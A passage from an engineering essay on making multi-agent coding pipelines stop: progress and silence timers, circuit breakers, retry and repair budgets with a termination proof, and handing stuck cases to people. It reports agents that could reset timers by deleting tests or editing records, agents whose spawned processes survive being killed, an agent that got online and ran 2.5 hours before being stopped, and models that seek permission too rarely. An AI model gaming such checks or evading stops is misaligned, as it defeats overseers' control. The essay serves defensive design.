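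The timer should therefore respond only to progress, and many events that look like progress can recur forever in a livelock:

| Event that resets the timer | Can a stuck coder and reviewer keep causing it? |
|---|---|
| The log grows | Yes, with every message |
| An agent reports progress | Yes |
| The coder submits a version it has never submitted before | Yes, by adding a comment |
| A failing test passes | Yes, each version fixes what the last one broke |
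| The number of failing tests reaches a new low | No, at most once for each test that failed at the start |

Only the last event guarantees that the timer runs out. If the first version fails *F* tests and the timer allows *P* minutes, the number of failing tests can reach a new low at most *F* times, so the run lasts at most (*F* + 1)*P* minutes after the first test result. The account-closing program starts with four failing tests, so with a 30-minute timer the maximum is two and a half hours. This method combines a ranking function with a clock, and unlike a plain limit on attempts, it also covers a call that never returns.

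The harness has to run the tests itself, using a copy that the coder can't edit. Deleting failing tests would gain the coder at most *F* resets, because the number of failing tests can't fall below zero. Write access to the stored record would be worse, because an agent could keep raising the lowest recorded count and reset the timer forever. For work without a suitable progress measure, such as the museum website, the watchdog can enforce only a deadline for the whole run.

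### Two timers

The design below uses one timer for silence and another for lack of progress. The watchdog stores all the values where the agents can't write to them.

```
when a case starts:
    lowest = none
    last_activity = last_progress = now

when an agent or tool finishes a step:
    last_activity = now

when the harness has run the protected tests:
    if lowest is none or failing < lowest:
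        lowest = failing
        last_progress = now

every 10 seconds:
    if now - last_activity > SILENCE_LIMIT:
        stop(case, "no activity")
    else if now - last_progress > PROGRESS_LIMIT:
        stop(case, "no progress")

stop(case, reason):
    block new model and tool calls for the case
    save the work, the log and the test results
    hand the case over, with the reason
```

The progress timer would eventually catch a deadlock too, because silent agents don't fix any tests. The silence timer catches it sooner and records a more useful reason. Both timers should pause while the harness waits for a person, and that wait needs its own deadline.

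The silence limit has to be longer than the slowest healthy step, which may be a long test run. If one healthy step in a thousand exceeds the limit, a run of 40 steps has about a 4% chance of a false alarm. Setting the limit at several times the usual step duration adds little expense, since silent agents rarely run up large charges.

To set the progress limit, a designer can check the longest time each past successful run went without a new low. In the ticket with the rounding error, the coder succeeded in round 7 after three rounds without improvement. At five minutes a round, that run went 20 minutes between new lows. A 15-minute limit would have stopped it at the end of round 6, while a 30-minute limit would have let it finish and still stopped the account-closing loop after nine rounds.

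Records of past runs become misleading once a limit is in force. The watchdog stops every run that goes too long without progress, so the successful runs on record all made progress at short intervals. A team that keeps recalculating the limit from these records will tend to set it too short. The team could avoid this by letting a small random sample of runs continue past the limit, within a fixed budget.

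### A busy machine that delivers nothing

Operating systems had a similar problem with network traffic. When a packet of data arrives, the network card interrupts the processor, which stops its other work and puts the packet in a queue. *Eliminating Receive Livelock in an Interrupt-driven Kernel* (Mogul and Ramakrishnan, 1996) showed that when packets arrive too fast, the processor spends all its time on interrupts and never forwards the packets. The queue fills up, and the system discards new packets after it has already done work on them. Mogul and Ramakrishnan call this receive livelock.

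Mogul and Ramakrishnan tested a router, which passes packets from one network to another, while it ran a program that screened packets as a firewall does. The router performed poorly above 2,000 packets a second and forwarded almost nothing at about 6,000. They measured progress by counting the packets that left the router. A watchdog that counted arriving packets would have registered rising activity even as forwarding nearly stopped.

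Eliminating the livelock took several steps because fixing one queue moved the problem to another. After the first change, an interrupt only started a polling routine, which then collected packets with further interrupts switched off. Output still fell almost to zero because the routine had no limit on how many packets it could take at a time, so it never finished with incoming packets and never sent any out. A quota of 10 to 20 packets per turn solved this.

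The screening program's own queue still overflowed, so Mogul and Ramakrishnan made the system stop accepting packets when that queue was 75% full and start again when it was down to 25%. They also added a timeout of about a millisecond in case the screening program had hung. The router could then forward packets at full speed, but other programs on it made no measurable progress until they also limited the share of processor time that packets could use. The Linux kernel has a similar mechanism called NAPI, which also turns off interrupts and polls for packets.

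An agent pipeline could fail in the same way. Suppose coders and reviewers share a limited number of model calls, and new tickets have priority over finished drafts. If tickets arrive fast enough, the coders use all the calls. Drafts go out of date while they wait for review, and the harness discards them. Every agent is busy, but no ticket closes. The router's fix would work here too. The harness should start no new tickets when the review queue is nearly full, and it should count closed tickets rather than drafts.

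It wouldn't help with the account-closing ticket, however. Receive livelock ends when traffic drops, but the coder and the reviewer generate their own traffic and would continue even if no other ticket arrived.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is software that stops a program from calling a service that keeps failing. Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* (2007) popularized the pattern. The breaker starts closed, so calls go through. After, say, five failures in a row, it opens, and further calls fail immediately without reaching the service. After a waiting period, the breaker lets one trial call through. It closes if that call succeeds and stays open for another waiting period if the call fails.

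If a breaker on all of its paid calls had allowed five failures and then one trial a minute, the accounting agent would have made about 65 calls in the hour instead of 15,000. At the same average price, those calls would have cost a little over $200 instead of $50,000. But a breaker that keeps allowing trial calls only slows a loop, so the agent would still have been retrying the next morning.

An ordinary breaker would never open on the account-closing ticket, because it counts errors and the reviewer's rejections are successful calls. A designer could have it count a rejection as a failure whenever the number of failing tests hasn't reached a new low, and require a person to close the breaker again. The breaker would then work much like the progress timer, but count attempts instead of minutes. It would still miss a deadlock, because the agents make no calls during one.

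### When the restart joins the loop

Hardware watchdogs usually restart the computer, which clears faults such as corrupted memory. But a restart leaves the account-closing ticket unchanged, so the coder and the reviewer would begin the same exchange again.

A restart can also disable the limit that would have ended the loop. With the 30-minute progress timer, the watchdog intervenes after nine rounds. If it responded by restarting a harness that allowed ten attempts but kept the count in memory, each restart would reset the count to zero before it reached ten. The loop would then never end, even though each safeguard works on its own.

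Tools that restart crashed programs also have limits, but these mostly catch fast failures. Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs on many machines, waits longer after each crash, by default 10 seconds, then 20, then 40, up to five minutes. But the delay resets to 10 seconds once the program has run for ten minutes without trouble, so a harness that looped for 45 minutes between restarts would look healthy every time.

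In Erlang, a programming language designed for telephone exchanges, a supervisor process restarts workers that fail, but only a limited number of times within a set period. If more restarts are needed, it shuts down its workers and then itself, and the supervisor above it has to deal with the failure. The default limit is one restart in five seconds, so a worker that failed every ten seconds would keep restarting forever.

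In July 1997, the Mars Pathfinder lander repeatedly restarted itself because an urgent task had missed its deadline. That task was waiting for a resource held by a low-priority weather task, and other work was keeping the weather task from running. The restarts kept the lander usable but did not fix the cause. Engineers had to reproduce the fault on a copy of the system on Earth and send the lander a corrected setting.

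The agent harness should store the attempt count, the lowest number of failing tests and the timer values outside any process that a watchdog might restart, so that a restart counts against the existing allowance. If a restarted run still makes no progress, another restart is unlikely to help, and the watchdog should hand the case over.

### Does some task finish, or does every task?

A harness that handles many tickets at once needs a separate progress timer for each. Suppose it has 50 open tickets and a single timer that resets whenever any of them closes. If other tickets close often enough to keep resetting the timer, the account-closing ticket can loop forever without setting it off.

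Maurice Herlihy made this distinction for concurrent programs in *Wait-Free Synchronization* (1991), contrasting programs in which some process always finishes with programs in which every process does. Herlihy, Victor Luchangco and Mark Moir added a weaker guarantee, obstruction-freedom, in 2003.

| Guarantee | In a concurrent program | In a harness with many tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction-free | A process finishes its operation if the others pause for long enough | A ticket closes if the harness pauses the others |
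| Lock-free | Some process always finishes after a finite number of steps | Some ticket always closes, but a particular one may never close |
| Wait-free | Every process finishes after a finite number of its own steps | Every ticket closes |

A single shared timer can enforce at most the lock-free guarantee. A separate timer for each ticket enforces something like the wait-free guarantee, if escalating a ticket counts as closing it.

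The comparison works best when agents interfere with each other. Suppose two coding agents edit the same file, and each one's change breaks the other's. Either could finish alone, so the arrangement is obstruction-free, but together they may never finish. The harness can solve this by pausing one until the other is done. Designers of obstruction-free programs do the same with a component called a contention manager.

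The comparison with concurrent algorithms fails for the account-closing ticket, which the coder and the reviewer could not finish even with every other agent paused. Concurrent algorithms are designed for operations that are possible and are delayed only by interference from other processes. A typical lock-free program reads a shared counter, finds 7, and writes 8 only if the counter is still 7. If the write fails, another process must have changed the counter. Each failed write therefore proves that another process has made an update, but a reviewer's rejection doesn't prove that any agent has made progress.

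Under Herlihy's definition, a wait-free program completes each operation in a finite number of steps. This doesn't guarantee a deadline, because a process takes no steps while the computer has it suspended. An agent can stall in the same way while it waits for a reply from an overloaded model provider, so the watchdog has to measure time as well as count steps.

### Where the watchdog runs

A watchdog should run in its own process, preferably on another machine, and the agents should have no permission to change it. It also has to control something the agents can't work without. Killing the coder's process may not be enough, because agents can start other processes, as Codex did in the $453 case and Ash did with its two endless programs.

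OpenAI's current system stops jobs by cutting off their access to the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, reports that a central system can stop model output for research jobs, including training and evaluation, within 35 seconds of a halt order. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, other models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model in training and, depending on the risk, raise an alert or pause the job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to the central system, and the software that runs the model refuses the job's next request. This can take up to 35 seconds because that software temporarily stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

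Thirty-five seconds is fast enough for most retry loops. At the accounting agent's rate, it would allow another 146 calls, costing about $490. But the 35 seconds start at the decision to stop, which may take much longer. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident in September, before OpenAI announced the new system. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got through to an outside chatbot, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. A quick stop mechanism would have saved most of that time only if the alert had triggered it or someone had ordered the stop at once.

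Cutting off the model also doesn't stop ordinary programs that an agent has already started. Ash's two programs could keep running without a language model. A complete stop therefore has to end every process in the agent's environment and revoke the agent's passwords and access keys.

### Who watches the watchdog?

A crashed watchdog raises no alarms, so it looks the same as a working one with nothing to report. A second watchdog could check the first, but it could crash as well.

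A better solution is to make the agents depend on the watchdog. The watchdog gives each run permission to continue for, say, one minute, and renews it every 20 seconds. If the watchdog crashes, the permission expires and the run stops within a minute. Engineers call this design fail-closed. OpenAI's *Control Room*, its account of the central system, describes the same choice, with model output stopping if the system goes down. 凤凰网 adds that output also stops if someone tampers with the system.

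The drawback is that a fault in the watchdog stops healthy runs along with stuck ones. If it were down 0.1% of the time, every agent would be idle for almost nine hours a year. That is a small loss for a company whose agents write code. A sudden stop could be dangerous if the agents keep a live service running, so the service needs a safe way to continue without them.

### Pausing, killing and handing over

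The watchdog can pause a run by refusing its next model or tool call while keeping its files and history. Pausing suits the progress timer, which will sometimes interrupt a healthy run, because a person who finds a false alarm can resume the run from where it stopped.

Killing a run is safer when it is spending quickly or doing damage, but it can leave work half finished. If the watchdog killed the accounting agent between two related changes to a ledger, the accounts might no longer balance. The harness can reduce this risk by grouping related changes so that the database applies all of them or none. A sensible watchdog pauses the run first, then kills it if any of its processes are still active after a short grace period.

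Neither action resolves the case, so the watchdog should also send a person the saved work, the test results and the reason for stopping, through a channel that still works if the harness has crashed. For the account-closing ticket, the watchdog can report only that the number of failing tests has not fallen below one for 30 minutes, but a person who reads the last two objections would probably see the conflict.

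## Which retry budgets make the whole pipeline stop?

A watchdog should rarely have to act, because the harness's own limits can end most loops first. But these limits usually apply to one loop at a time, and a pipeline can run forever even if every loop in it has a limit. This can happen if the counters reset when a failure sends work back to an earlier step.

### What current limits count

LangGraph limits the number of rounds, which it calls super-steps, in a run. According to its JavaScript documentation, the default limit is 25, and exceeding it raises an error. If the coder and the reviewer each take one super-step per attempt, this allows about twelve attempts.

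Super-steps are hard to convert into model calls. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi describes a run that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls without exceeding a limit of 50. A reply explains that simultaneous tool calls share one super-step, so the run probably took 33 to 35 super-steps. Each function that runs before or after a model call can also use a super-step. By the reply's formula, a limit of 50 allows 25 model calls without such functions, but only 12 with one before and one after every call. Adding two such functions could therefore halve the number of attempts even if the limit stays the same.

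The default for Python is less clear. LangChain's *recursion_limit* gives 25, and another LangChain reference page lists 25 as the LangGraph default. But krishnaik.in's *When a loop will not stop*, a tutorial for LangGraph 1.2, describes a default so high that a sensible program never reaches it. Setting the limit explicitly doesn't always work. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf raised it to 100, which worked locally, but the deployed program still stopped at 25.

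OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, counts turns. In each turn, the current agent calls the model once, and the software carries out any tool calls or hands over to another agent. Tessl's *core agents*, a third-party copy of the reference for version 0.6.0, gives a default limit of ten turns. OpenAI's *Running agents* says that exceeding the limit raises an error, unless the programmer supplies a function that returns a final output instead. The example function returns an apology for not finishing, which works in a chat with a person, but in a pipeline the next agent could mistake the apology for the finished work.

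Microsoft's Agent Framework limits the rounds of tool calls within a request, but Bhardwaj and colleagues could find no documented limit on tokens or elapsed time. They report a similar gap in a harness that DeepSeek released in August 2026. It limits the number of rounds, and its documentation lists token, cost and time budgets as future work. *Loop Engineering* (Hightower, 2026) describes agent-loop, an open-source program that stops after 20 iterations by default, even if the work is unfinished.

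Some systems retry without limit. One is Temporal, which saves a program's progress so that it can continue after a crash. It divides the program into a workflow, which coordinates the work, and activities, which are steps that can fail, such as calls to a language model. By default, Temporal never retries a whole workflow but retries a failed activity forever. The wait between retries starts at one second and doubles until it reaches 100 seconds. An activity that failed instantly every time would run about 864 times a day.

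A rejection doesn't normally trigger these retries, just as it doesn't open an ordinary circuit breaker. But if a programmer makes the review step raise an error whenever the reviewer rejects the work, Temporal will repeat the review of the same draft until the reviewer accepts it, which might never happen.

Temporal's page on retry policies generally favors limiting total time over limiting attempts, but its *Error Handling & Retry Patterns* recommends limiting attempts when each one uses a paid service, as most agent steps do. Cadence, a similar system, rejects a retry policy that sets neither a maximum number of attempts nor a time limit, according to its documentation.

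| Tool | What the limit counts | Default | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph for JavaScript | Super-steps in a run | 25 | An error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.6.0 | Turns in a run | 10 | An error, or an output the programmer chose |
| agent-loop | Iterations | 20 | The loop stops |
| Temporal | Attempts at one activity | No limit | An error, if the programmer has set a limit |

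Reaching any of these limits doesn't notify a person unless a programmer adds that step. In Temporal's *Fixed Count of Retries*, the programmer can add it where the workflow receives an error, after three attempts including the first. The workflow's code can then fail the workflow, raise an alert or escalate.

### When a failure reopens finished work

Bhardwaj and colleagues define a bounded loop as a generator, an independent verifier and a budget declared before the run. They connect these loops into a pipeline where each step waits for the steps it depends on.

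A pipeline also needs a way to go back, because a coder may be unable to write a working program from a bad plan. In a repair, the harness responds to a step that has used up its attempts by reopening an earlier, finished step and everything that depends on it. The reopened steps get their attempts back, since otherwise they might have none left. But a single loop is guaranteed to end only because its count of remaining attempts never rises, and this reset removes that guarantee.

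Suppose one step writes the part of the account-closing program that erases names, and another writes the audit log. When the log step fails because the names are missing, the harness reopens the erasure step. When the erasure step fails because the log still contains a name, the harness reopens the log step. Each step may request two repairs, and reopening a step resets all its counters.

| Repair | Step that failed | Repairs left for the erasure step | Repairs left for the log step |
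|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | Log | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Erasure | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Log | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Erasure | 1 | 2 |

The two steps can repeat this forever because neither repair counter reaches zero. They stay within every limit in the configuration file, and an engineer who checked either step would find repairs left.

Restoring the counters when a step is reopened causes this kind of loop. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute it to counting repairs separately for each step, but the run would stop after four repairs if reopening a step restored its attempts and not its repairs. In their design, a step can reopen only steps it depends on, so two steps couldn't reopen each other. But the reopened part of the pipeline always includes the step that failed, so a single step could keep requesting repairs forever if its repair counter were also restored.

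### Why a shared repair budget works

Bhardwaj and colleagues solve this with a global budget of *R* repair rounds, which all steps share and which is never replenished. Their software will not run a pipeline that uses repair without such a budget, or one whose steps declare different values for it.

The proof uses a pair of numbers, (repair rounds left, attempts left). Pairs are compared by the first number before the second, as with the pair used for database queries in *Post-SQLFix*. Each attempt lowers the second number and leaves the first unchanged. Each repair lowers the first number, so the pair falls even if the second number rises. Starting a step changes neither number, but the harness can start each step only once per round. Since the pair can't keep falling forever, the run must end.

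The same argument gives a maximum. There are at most *R* + 1 rounds, the original one and *R* repairs, and in each round a step can use at most its own cap. If the caps are *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on, then

total attempts ≤ (*R* + 1)(*m*₁ + *m*₂ + …).

For example, a pipeline might plan, code and then run integration tests, with caps of 3, 5 and 4 attempts and two repair rounds. Each repair restores all 12 attempts, so the pipeline can make at most 3 × 12 = 36. In the longest run, the pair (repairs left, attempts left) falls from (2, 12) to (2, 0), a repair changes it to (1, 12), and the run ends at (0, 0) after two repairs.

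The true maximum can be lower. If a failed integration test reopens only the coding step and the test itself, each repair restores nine attempts instead of twelve, so the run can use at most 12 + 9 + 9 = 30 attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues keep the looser formula because anyone can calculate it from the configuration file before authorising the run.

On the account-closing ticket, the plan might pass on its first attempt and the coding step might fail all five of its attempts. Without repair, the run would stop after those six attempts. With two repair rounds that reopen the planning step, it could repeat them twice more and stop after 18. Repair is worth the extra attempts when a better plan would solve the problem, but no plan can satisfy this ticket.

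The closest earlier work, a proposal by Wei that Bhardwaj and colleagues discuss, avoids the problem by never reopening a finished step. Its maximum is the sum of the caps, which is 12 in this example. Allowing repair multiplies that maximum by exactly *R* + 1.

Separate repair allowances would also guarantee that the pipeline stops if nothing restored them, and the same proof would work with their sum in place of *R*. But the sum grows with the number of steps, so ten steps with two repairs each would give a multiplier of 21 instead of 3. With a shared budget, one step that keeps failing can use up all the repairs before a later step needs one. A designer could combine the two by giving each step a small allowance that is never restored, within a shared maximum.

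### Retries inside retries

The formula counts attempts, and one attempt can involve many model calls. If each attempt involves ten calls, the 36 attempts can involve up to 360. If the software also tries each call up to three times when the model provider returns an error, the maximum is 1,080 requests.

Each layer of software may add its own retries. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* runs the steps of a LangGraph program as activities with their own retry policy, and its sample code allows three attempts per activity. Documentation for an old version of LangChain, *Dealing with API Errors*, gives a default of up to six retries for a failed model request, or seven requests in total. If a pipeline had both layers and each attempt ran as one activity, the maximum would be 36 × 3 × 10 × 7 = 7,560 requests, even though no single setting would look excessive.

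Normal runs stay far below this number. If 2% of requests fail independently and the software allows three tries, 360 calls need about 367 requests on average. But failures are rarely independent. During an outage, nearly every request fails, so one call can produce 21 requests before its step fails. If the harness then treats the error as a rejection, the next attempt produces another 21.

A designer can keep retries from multiplying across layers by allowing them in only one layer, or by making all layers share a single request limit. Checking each layer's default also helps, because one layer without a limit leaves the total number of retries unlimited.

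### What the proof assumes

Like the proof for a single loop, the theorem assumes that every call returns and that no step is waiting for a person. A step that Temporal retries forever may never return, so the harness's counter would not increase. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software limits how long the generator can run but never interrupts the verifier, because an interrupted check gives no verdict. If the verifier hangs, something else, such as a watchdog, has to stop the run.

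The count of repair rounds must also survive a restart. Bhardwaj and colleagues' harness reads it from a permanent log instead of keeping it in memory. They removed this protection to check that their tests would detect its absence. The test never finished, instead of reporting a failure, because each restart gave the run a new repair budget.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their controller, the part of the harness that enforces the limits, on a task where the worker had to add missing checksums to records. The worker fixed one record per attempt, and the cap was ten attempts. With one to ten faulty records, the loop finished after one attempt per record. With 12 and 16, it stopped after ten attempts. All nine results matched the predictions.

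Four more runs tested a rule that stops the loop after three attempts without progress. The worker made progress on the first 0, 1, 2 and 4 attempts and then stalled, and the loop stopped after 3, 4, 5 and 7 attempts respectively, as predicted. Compared with running to the cap of ten, the rule saved three to seven attempts. Seven attempts take nearly six minutes at 48 seconds each, the median that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured with a real provider.

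These 13 results show only that the controller counts correctly. The worker was an ordinary program that repaired a set number of records, so the tests did not measure how language models behave. The researchers took the task from their own catalogue, and the controller is their own product. Each test involved a single loop without repair, so none tested the formula with *R* + 1. The evidence for that formula is the proof and separate tests of the software's rules.

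Testing the counting was still worthwhile. The progress rule had once failed for every worker that ran as a separate process, because the software compared the work with an old copy that was never updated. Bhardwaj and colleagues also found six limits that they had declared but nothing enforced. A declared limit is therefore weak evidence that a run will stop, but a team can test it by giving the harness a worker that never succeeds and counting the attempts.

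### A time limit for every unfinished state

A protocol can also guarantee termination by limiting how long a case can stay in each state. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) uses this approach for a knowledge base that many agents maintain together. An agent proposes an entry, others review it, and an accepted entry becomes active. Agents can later dispute an active entry, and an agent whose entry is rejected can revise and resubmit it.

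An entry could cycle forever between active and disputed, or between rejected and resubmitted. Johnson limits the number of disputes and resubmissions and sets a timeout for each unfinished state. Suppose a review can take up to one day and a dispute up to two, and each dispute is followed by another review. If each submission can face three disputes, it spends at most 1 + 3 × (2 + 1) = 10 days in these states. Two resubmissions make three submissions in total, so the maximum is 30 days, although Johnson's formula adds one more fixed period to each submission.

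Like Bhardwaj and colleagues' formula, this calculation multiplies the budget for one round by the number of resets plus one. But Johnson's limits are measured in time, so a reviewer that never answers can't hold up an entry. Only the central software that changes the states has to keep working.

But Johnson describes the timeouts in two incompatible ways. In the protocol description, an entry whose dispute times out stays frozen until an administrator reviews it, but in the argument that every entry reaches a final state, every timeout leads to rejection. The argument fails under the first version, because a disputed entry is not in a final state and nothing forces the administrator to act. Johnson calls the argument informal and leaves a rigorous check to future work. The simulations never reached the limit on disputes, so they provide no evidence about it.

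The result of a timeout matters as much as its length. By default, Johnson's protocol accepts a proposal if no agent objects within a set time, such as three hours. If all the reviewers had crashed, the protocol would still accept the proposal on time, even though no reviewer had read it. A harness for the coder and the reviewer should never treat silence as acceptance.

### Limits that travel with a request

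A central counter works only if one program monitors all the activity. When agents on different machines pass work to each other, each request can carry its own limit.

The internet has long used this method. Each packet contains a "time to live" number, often 64 at the start, and every router that forwards the packet subtracts one. When the number reaches zero, the router discards the packet and normally notifies the sender. If two misconfigured routers keep passing a packet back and forth, a packet that started at 64 is discarded after at most 64 steps, even though neither router keeps a record of it.

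Email has a similar protection. Each server that handles a message adds a line to the message's header, and servers refuse messages with too many of these lines, often around a hundred. This stops the loop when two mailboxes forward everything to each other. It doesn't stop a loop between two out-of-office replies, because each reply is a new message with a new header. Mail programs therefore mark automatic replies and don't automatically reply to marked messages.

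Amazon's Lambda, a service that runs small programs in response to events, stops a chain of events after it has triggered the same program about 16 times, and notifies the account's owner. *Infinite recursion protection* describes a comparable limit in Bubble, a tool for building apps without code. By default, Bubble stops a chain after workflows have scheduled themselves or each other ten times in a row, and emails the app's administrators.

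A ticket shared by the coder and the reviewer could start with a budget of 20 handoffs. The harness would subtract one each time either agent passed the ticket on, so work on it would stop after ten attempts. The harness has to do the subtracting, and any new request an agent creates must inherit the remaining number. Otherwise, an agent could restart the count by opening a new ticket for the same work, just as an automatic reply starts a new header.

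This type of limit controls the length of a chain but not the total work. If every agent passes a request to two others, a limit of ten handoffs still allows 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 messages. In the $78,000 case, Codex created 826 child tasks from one request, and a depth limit might have allowed all of them. Dividing the remaining handoffs among the new requests limits the total, as Huang's method for detecting termination divides its weight. A request with 20 handoffs left that creates two subtasks would use two and split the other 18 between them, so the total could never exceed 20.

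### Do limits cut off work that would have succeeded?

Any limit will sometimes stop a run that was about to succeed, as a nine-round limit would have done with the museum website. LangGraph's limit of 25 super-steps can be too low for a long task that is going well. The krishnaik.in tutorial advises that raising this limit is almost never the right response, because the error means the loop can't make progress. That is true of its example, a step that leads only back to itself, but not of every run that reaches the limit.

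How much a limit costs depends on how the chance of acceptance changes. If it stays at 30%, a limit of ten attempts cuts off fewer than 3% of the runs that would have succeeded. If it falls from one attempt to the next, another attempt is worth paying for only while

chance of acceptance × value of the accepted work > cost of an attempt.

If an attempt costs 50 cents, the loop should continue until the next attempt's chance of success falls below 2.5% for work worth $20, or below 10% for work worth $5. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment with the repeated message, no round after the fourth fixed more than about 7% of the remaining mistakes. At these prices, the later rounds could have been worth running for the $20 task but not for the $5 one.

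This rule assumes that accepted work is good, but repairs also give bad work more chances to pass. In the pipeline with caps of 3, 5 and 4, two repairs let the integration test run twelve times instead of four. If errors are independent and the test wrongly accepts bad work 2% of the time, the chance of passing bad work rises from 8% to 22%.

Much of the harm from reaching a limit is lost work. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user could not retrieve the final output or the last tool result after exceeding OpenAI's turn limit, although the agent seemed to have finished part of the task. nirgi had the same worry about LangGraph, and the reply recommends saving the state after each super-step so that the program can read the unfinished work or resume the run with a higher limit.

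The sample program in that reply resumes automatically and raises the limit from 50 to 200. Doing this once is safe because the total still has a maximum. A program that did it after every error would have no overall limit, for the same reason that restored repair counters fail.

A harness can also give more time to runs that are improving and still guarantee that they stop. For example, it could allow three extra attempts each time the number of failing tests reaches a new low, which can happen only a limited number of times.

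## When the retries run out, does a human receive the case?

Limits on attempts, time and repairs can stop a pipeline, but someone still has to decide whether privacy or the audit log takes priority on the account-closing ticket. Whether that person sees the question depends on what the harness does after the last attempt.

### Stopping without telling anyone

A harness that reaches its retry limit can lose the case in several ways. It can return the last draft as if the reviewer had accepted it, as Wu and colleagues' loop does when it commits its current plan. It can drop the task and leave only a status such as "failed" that nobody looks at. It can also raise an error, which helps only if it reaches a person.

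A tutorial on freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, shows how easily an error can go unnoticed. Its agent loop has a limit of five model calls or 15,000 tokens. At the limit, the code prints a notice that includes the words "surface to human reviewer" and raises an exception. The tutorial's rationale is that nobody can ignore an uncaught exception, but the loop catches this one, writes a row to a database and returns a result marked as unsuccessful. The example program then prints "BREACH" on the terminal. The tutorial recommends running the program on a schedule, and usually nobody is at the terminal to read the message during a scheduled run.

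Some systems pass the case to another agent. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), "self-escalation" means a junior model estimates its chance of success and defers to a stronger model when that seems worthwhile. This can solve a hard programming problem, but the stronger model has no more authority than the coder to choose between privacy and the audit log. The harness should count the stronger model's attempts against the same budget and call a person if they fail too.

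A reliable handover has to meet three conditions. Every run that ends without acceptance, including one that crashes or is cancelled, must go to a human. The harness must hand over the case itself, without waiting for a model to request it. It must also set aside time and money for the report before the work begins.

### Agents are poor judges of when to ask

An alternative is to let the agents ask for help when they need it. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with four leading models from early 2026. Each of the 300 programming and database tasks had three to five gaps in its instructions, and 22% of the gaps were contradictions, like the one in the account-closing ticket. For example, one database question was about schools in northern California but named schools in the south. The agents could question a simulated person, who answered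 only questions about the gaps.

With complete instructions, the models solved 67–91% of the tasks within three tries. When they had to notice gaps in the instructions and ask about them, they solved 1–39%. On the programming tasks, the best model asked about only 36% of the gaps. Contradictions were probably the easiest kind of gap to notice from the instructions alone, since both statements often appear there. Newer models may do better, and Trinh and colleagues improved a smaller model by training it to ask.

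Models also ask for permission less often than their own judgments suggest they should. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) showed ten models a proposed action, such as permanently deleting a file, and had them choose whether to go ahead or check with the user. The models then carried out some of the same tasks with tools. All ten checked less often when acting, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Part of the drop may come from the setup, because the acting models did not see the proposed action and could choose a safer one.

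In other tests, three of the models followed explicit written rules almost perfectly, so an instruction to call a person after ten rejections would probably work nearly every time. But a counter in the harness uses less compute and doesn't depend on the model.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, in everyday use, Claude Code requested clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by collecting diagnostic information or test results (21%). Repeated failure was not among the five most common reasons, though some of the requests for diagnostic information may have come from stuck agents. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

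An agent should therefore be able to end the loop early by asking for help. If no agent asks, the case still has to go to a person when the retries run out.

### Pass, reject and unable to judge

The verifier's verdict can also lead the harness to call a person early. Bhardwaj and colleagues allow three verdicts: pass, reject and "incapacity", which means the verifier could not judge the output. Incapacity ends the run at once, even if attempts remain, because the generator can't fix a broken verifier.

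An unreadable file leads to this verdict only if the file belongs to the verifier. Before Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote this rule down, 24 checkers in their catalogue also returned the verdict for empty or malformed submissions. A malformed file from the generator therefore ended the run when an error message might have been enough.

Under this rule, the account-closing ticket would still use up all its attempts. The reviewer can read the code and correctly finds that it breaks a requirement, so it rejects the code every time. A designer could add a fourth verdict for requirements that contradict each other, and escalate those cases immediately. A language-model reviewer would sometimes use this verdict wrongly. If the harness made it quote the two requirements, a person could dismiss most mistakes in a minute or two.

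A wrong acceptance never reaches a person under any of these rules. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 checks in their catalogue that could pass work because the thing they were checking was missing. An empty ledger, for example, always balances. After repair, the checks made no wrong acceptances on the tests that had exposed these faults. The researchers then tested the repaired checks on files that had kept their structure but lost their content, such as a contract with all its headings but no text beneath them. The checks accepted 14 of 60 such files.

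### Keeping something back for the report

A run that uses its whole time limit on attempts has no time left to explain what went wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore divide the declared time limit *W* into *W* − *r* for the work and *r* for a written handoff. With ten attempts of 90 seconds each and 90 seconds reserved for the handoff, *W* is 990 seconds and the work stops after 900. Allowing an extra turn after the limit would be simpler but would make the real limit longer than the declared one.

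The worker gets this last turn after any limit ends the run, including the limit on attempts without progress. If the turn hangs or fails, the run loses only the reserve, and its recorded outcome stays the same. People who use the off switch get no handoff, because they want the spending to stop immediately.

The reserve has to be long enough for a real model to finish a turn. Across 31 turns with four providers, a quarter took longer than about 72 seconds. Of the 69 loops in the catalogue, 65 originally allowed only 60 seconds in total for ten attempts. Nobody noticed because the test worker finished in 0.4 seconds and the software didn't enforce the limit during an attempt.

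The model itself may have failed, for example during a provider's outage. A well-designed harness therefore first writes a plain report from its own records, without calling the model, and uses the reserve only to add the agent's explanation. It can send the plain report even after somebody uses the off switch, since the ticket's owner may not know about the cancellation. Designers can also reserve money for the handoff, such as 50 cents of a $5 budget.

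### What the report has to contain

Besides the items on Roitman's list for a handover, such as the original task and the evidence, the report should state what kind of answer the harness needs and what will happen without one. For the account-closing ticket, the report could look like this:

| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | When a customer closes an account, should the system erase the name at once or keep it in the log for ninety days? |
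| Kind of answer | A choice between two requirements, by someone with authority over both |
| Reason for stopping | Ten attempts used, with one test still failing since round 3 |
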